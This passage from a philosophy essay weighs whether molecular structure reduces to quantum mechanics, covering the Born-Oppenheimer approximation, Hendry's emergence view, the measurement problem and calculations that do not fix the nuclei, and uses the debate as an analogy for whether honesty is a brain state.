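Critics say that this puts the structure in by hand, and in practice it often does. The relative positions of nine nuclei depend on 21 numbers, so trying just ten values of each would take 10²¹ calculations. Chemists therefore start from arrangements they have reason to expect. In *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?*, Lombardi, Fortin and colleagues (2025) point out that there is no recipe for choosing these arrangements, and that chemists rely on experience and intuition. But chemists need these starting points because computing time is limited. This doesn't show that the valleys are missing from the landscape until a chemist looks for them.

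A deeper complaint concerns step 2. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the spread in a particle's position and the spread in its momentum can't both be very small:

> σₓσₚ ≥ ħ/2

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A nucleus that stayed exactly still at an exact point would have no spread in either. Olimpia Lombardi, Hasok Chang and Nancy Cartwright have all argued that the approximation therefore conflicts with the theory to which chemistry is supposed to reduce.

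In *On the Quantum Theory of Molecules*, Huggett, Ladyman and Thébault (2024) reply that the method assumes only that nuclei stay near a low point and have much less kinetic energy than the electrons, not that they are really still. This assumption is consistent with quantum mechanics. The method uses fixed positions to build a wavefunction of the whole molecule, in which the nuclei are spread out as the uncertainty principle requires. Archimedes similarly used polygons to estimate the area of a circle without assuming that circles have corners.

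Lombardi and her co-authors answered that they had never doubted the final wavefunction. They object to the step that replaces quantum quantities with ordinary numbers. Physicists can often justify a step like this by letting some quantity grow without limit, but in this case letting the nuclei become infinitely heavy gives an equation with no stable molecules. Huggett and colleagues rely on work by the mathematician Thierry Jecko, who avoids a related problem by considering only the low energies at which a molecule holds together. His method uses some experimental information about the range of energies, but none about where the nuclei are. Lombardi and colleagues object that it also holds the nuclei fixed at an intermediate step.

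Huggett and his co-authors seem right that a fictitious step in a calculation does not stop the result from being quantum mechanical. Reductions often involve approximations, as when Newton treated planets as tiny compared with the sun. But the symmetry problem arises in the full equation, before any approximation, so defending the approximation does not solve it.

### Hendry's case for emergence

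Hendry calls the full Hamiltonian "resultant" and one with a structure built into it "configurational". Chemists use configurational Hamiltonians to explain how molecules behave, and Hendry thinks the resultant Hamiltonian could not supply the structure even in principle. He concludes that structure is strongly emergent. Seifert (2020), in *The strong emergence of molecular structure*, finds three claims in this view: that the world has levels, that chemical properties supervene on physical ones, and that a molecule's structure has causal powers that its particles lack. On this view, the structure exerts these powers through "downward causation", by partly determining how the molecule's own electrons and nuclei behave.

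An opponent of reduction could say the same about honesty. Anna's honesty would depend on her brain, but it would affect her neurons in ways that no theory of neurons alone could predict.

Seifert argues that downward causation makes sense for molecules only when the structure at one moment affects the same molecule's particles at a later moment. The structure can't produce the properties it depends on at that same moment. Everyday examples of the permitted form are unproblematic. In one of Jaegwon Kim's, a man walks to the kitchen for a drink of water, and ten seconds later all his organs are in the kitchen.

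Even this version faces three objections. The most damaging seems to be that Hendry's evidence counts equally against supervenience, which he accepts. If the shared Hamiltonian means that ethanol and dimethyl ether are physically alike, they differ chemically without differing physically, which supervenience rules out. If they do differ physically, the shared Hamiltonian shows much less than Hendry needs. Seifert also finds it unclear what the assumption of definite nuclear positions contributes to Hendry's argument, and notes that some accounts of causation do not allow a structure to act on its own particles.

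Scerri objects that the gap may be temporary. In Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, physicists had to assume that an electron's energy comes in fixed steps, but they could later derive this from quantum mechanics. Molecular structure could also turn out to be derivable. Scerri also thinks that those who believe in emergence have the burden of proof.

Hendry's claim in *Structure, scale and emergence* (2021) is easier to accept. Molecules are never still. The two ends of an ethane molecule, for instance, rotate around the bond that joins them. Hendry therefore takes a substance's structure to be whatever stays the same across all the conditions in which the substance exists. The lattice of table salt lasts only until the salt melts, at 801 °C. Whether some nuclei and electrons form a molecule depends on their energy, their surroundings and how long they hold together. Reductionists could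 agree with most of this. It also suggests a sensible way to think about honesty, as what stays the same in a person across many jobs, friends and temptations.

### Whether the puzzle is about measurement

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. But when someone measures where the particle is, they find it in one place. The Schrödinger equation alone doesn't explain why, and physicists call this the measurement problem. Franklin and Seifert, in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, argue that the puzzles about molecular structure are special cases of it. In a plain-language version for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, they give the example of eight carbon and eight hydrogen atoms, which can form cubane, whose carbon atoms sit at the corners of a cube, or styrene,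 the liquid used to make polystyrene. In certain circumstances, the atoms could be in a superposition of both.

Scerri had earlier suggested something similar. He proposed that a newly formed molecule with ethanol's nine nuclei is briefly in a superposition of the possible isomers. Contact with its surroundings, even with a grain of dust, then leaves just one of them, typically within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). This process, called decoherence, would make emergence and downward causation unnecessary.

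What happens to the other possibilities depends on how we solve the measurement problem. On the many-worlds interpretation, some worlds afterwards contain cubane and others contain styrene. On other views, the wavefunction collapses to a single outcome, or the particles had definite positions all along. Franklin and Seifert therefore think that we have to choose a solution before we can settle whether structure reduces or emerges.

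Fortin and Lombardi (2021), in *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, reply that a solution to the measurement problem would be relevant but not enough. In a later paper with colleagues, they argue that a symmetrical state would have to include every possible arrangement of the nuclei with equal weight. Chemists should then find all the arrangements equally often, but they find only a few.

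This objection seems too strong. Symmetry requires equal weights only for arrangements that we can turn into one another by rotation, reflection or swapping identical nuclei, and none of these operations turns ethanol into dimethyl ether. Ethanol also has the lower energy, so the lowest-energy state of those 35 particles should be almost entirely ethanol. Dimethyl ether would be a different state, which lasts because the molecule would have to break strong bonds to become ethanol. If so, the standard example of the problem is one of the easier cases, and a poor example of Franklin and Seifert's thesis, because there may be no significant superposition to explain.

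Mirror-image molecules are a harder case. The left-handed and right-handed forms have the same energy, so each state of definite energy contains both equally. Yet a chemist can keep a bottle of just one form, and often only one form of a drug works. Hendry objects to the explanation that the surroundings select a form, because if the surroundings are just more molecules, the same symmetrical equation applies to them. The proteins a drug interacts with, for example, have their own handedness, which also needs explaining. Esser, in *Relational Quantum Mechanics, Causal Composition, and Molecular Structure*, adds that choosing an interpretation of quantum mechanics is not enough, because we generally lack detailed models of how interactions shape molecules.

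### Calculations that do not fix the nuclei

For small molecules, researchers can now solve the full equation numerically without holding the nuclei still at any stage, but they then have to find a structure in the solution. As recently as 2018, *Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Molecular Structure Theory* reported that there was no rigorous and practical definition of structure that did not rely on the Born-Oppenheimer approximation.

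Mauricio Cafiero and Ludwik Adamowicz had met this difficulty in 2004 with a molecule made of three hydrogen nuclei and two electrons. They calculated average distances between the nuclei, but since the nuclei are identical, the average covers all three pairs. Suppose that it is 1.70 bohr (a bohr is about 0.053 nanometres). The nuclei could form a triangle with every side 1.70 bohr long. They could also lie in a straight line with gaps of 1.275 bohr, since

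> (1.275 + 1.275 + 2.55) / 3 = 1.70

They could confirm that the molecule was triangular only by using three different kinds of hydrogen nucleus.

In *Quantum Definition of Molecular Structure*, Lang, Cezar and colleagues (2024) solved the problem for a molecule with three identical nuclei of deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. They defined a structure as a group of similar arrangements that are together highly probable, ignoring how the molecule is turned and which identical nucleus is which. Starting from a deliberately asymmetric arrangement, they sampled the positions of the three nuclei and two electrons in three million steps, using probabilities from the full wavefunction. They kept 30,000 of the sampled arrangements, rotated them to match as closely as possible, compared them, and used a program to pick out the most typical one.

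The new method gave the molecule the shape of an almost perfect equilateral triangle, with sides of about 1.69 bohr. The Born-Oppenheimer approximation gives 1.65. The difference may arise because the new method includes the molecule's vibrations, which tend to lengthen the average distances. *Emergence* (2025), a review of emergence across the sciences, concludes that researchers can predict molecular structure from quantum theory in practice and not just in principle.

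That is true of this molecule, and it refutes the claim that structure appears only if someone first fixes the nuclei. But five particles are far fewer than ethanol's 35, and the result does not address the mirror-image problem of why handed molecules exist in just one form, which Lang and colleagues call an open problem. Ammonia is less of a problem. It is shaped like an umbrella, and its lowest-energy state is a superposition of the umbrella pointing one way and the other. Under the new definition, however, both are the same structure, because rotating the molecule and swapping two identical hydrogen nuclei turns one into the other.

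*Where does a molecule begin?* (Peverati, 2026) examines when structure first appears, using a system of one electron and two identical positive particles whose mass can vary. Peverati calculates how heavy these particles must be before each excited level can exist, and covers all 23 levels that appear below about 100 electron masses. Real nuclei are far heavier, which is why the Born-Oppenheimer approximation works so well for them. In calculations like these, structure is something physicists can investigate by changing a mass, rather than an extra ingredient.

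### Structure as a relation or a disposition

In *Reframing the Reduction-Emergence Debate around Chemistry* (2025), Seifert asks what structure would be if an isolated molecule had none. On one account, it is a relation to the surroundings, so a molecule has a structure only when it interacts with something. On another, it is a disposition to show one of several structures when triggered by X-rays or other measurements, much as a glass is disposed to break.

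Seifert gives the example of Alan, a man alone in a room. If politeness is a relation to other people, Alan is neither polite nor rude while he is alone. If it is a disposition, he may be polite even if he never meets anyone. The dispositional account seems better for politeness. Few of us think that a polite person stops being polite when alone, any more than an honest person stops being honest.

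Both accounts weaken the usual argument against reducing chemistry. If structure is relational, an isolated molecule has none, so the absence of structure from its quantum description is not a failure of quantum mechanics. However, David Wallace has pointed out that decoherence can also happen inside an isolated molecule, in which case it is unclear what the structure is a relation to. If structure is a disposition, quantum mechanics describes it by giving the range of structures that a molecule could show. Seifert calls this a thinner kind of reduction, in which one quantum description corresponds to many chemical ones. Other forms of emergence remain possible on either account.

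### What carries over to honesty

The isomers differ from Clara and Delia in their internal states. Ethanol and dimethyl ether have the same parts and obey the same equation, but their particles are in different states. Clara and Delia have exactly the same internal state, but their societies differ over promising. The moral case that matches the isomers would be two people with equal numbers of neurons, one honest and one not, and nobody thinks this is a problem for the view that honesty is a brain state.

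The relational account of structure is closer to the practice view. Philosophers, including Lewis, often treat shape as the best example of an intrinsic property. If even a molecule's shape depends on its surroundings, we should be slower to assume that a person's honesty can't depend on the person's surroundings. But the two views require different kinds of surroundings. For the relational account, almost anything that interacts with the molecule in the right way is enough, including light or a grain of dust, whereas the practice view requires other people who make promises and hold one another to them. A molecule's surroundings also don't set a standard of right and wrong for it, any more than a mouse's habitat does.

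If physicists derived the structure of every molecule from the full Schrödinger equation, they could explain the shapes of the receptors in Anna's brain, but whether she gave the right change would still depend on prices that other people set. If Hendry is right that structure is irreducible, honesty could still be a brain state. Neuroscientists take the structures of molecules for granted, so a reduction of honesty to neurons doesn't have to continue down to electrons.

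Opponents of reduction can reasonably conclude that a trait can be irreducible without being mysterious. Chemists name substances and design drugs by their structures, although philosophers still disagree about whether structure can be reduced. The point would hold even if chemistry were completely reduced, since electromagnetism also failed to reduce to mechanics and nobody considers it supernatural. But it doesn't show that honesty is irreducible, and the evidence from molecules gives little support to the idea that a person's character causally affects her neurons.

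Reductionists may conclude that a long failure to derive something is weak evidence that nobody ever will. Cafiero and Adamowicz could not tell a triangle from a line when the nuclei were identical. Twenty years later Lang, Adamowicz and their colleagues could, partly because they had a better definition of molecular structure. People who search brains and AI models for honesty would also benefit from a better definition of it. That definition would be harder to write because it has to distinguish honest acts from dishonest ones, whereas Lang and colleagues never had to judge whether a triangle was the right shape for their molecule.
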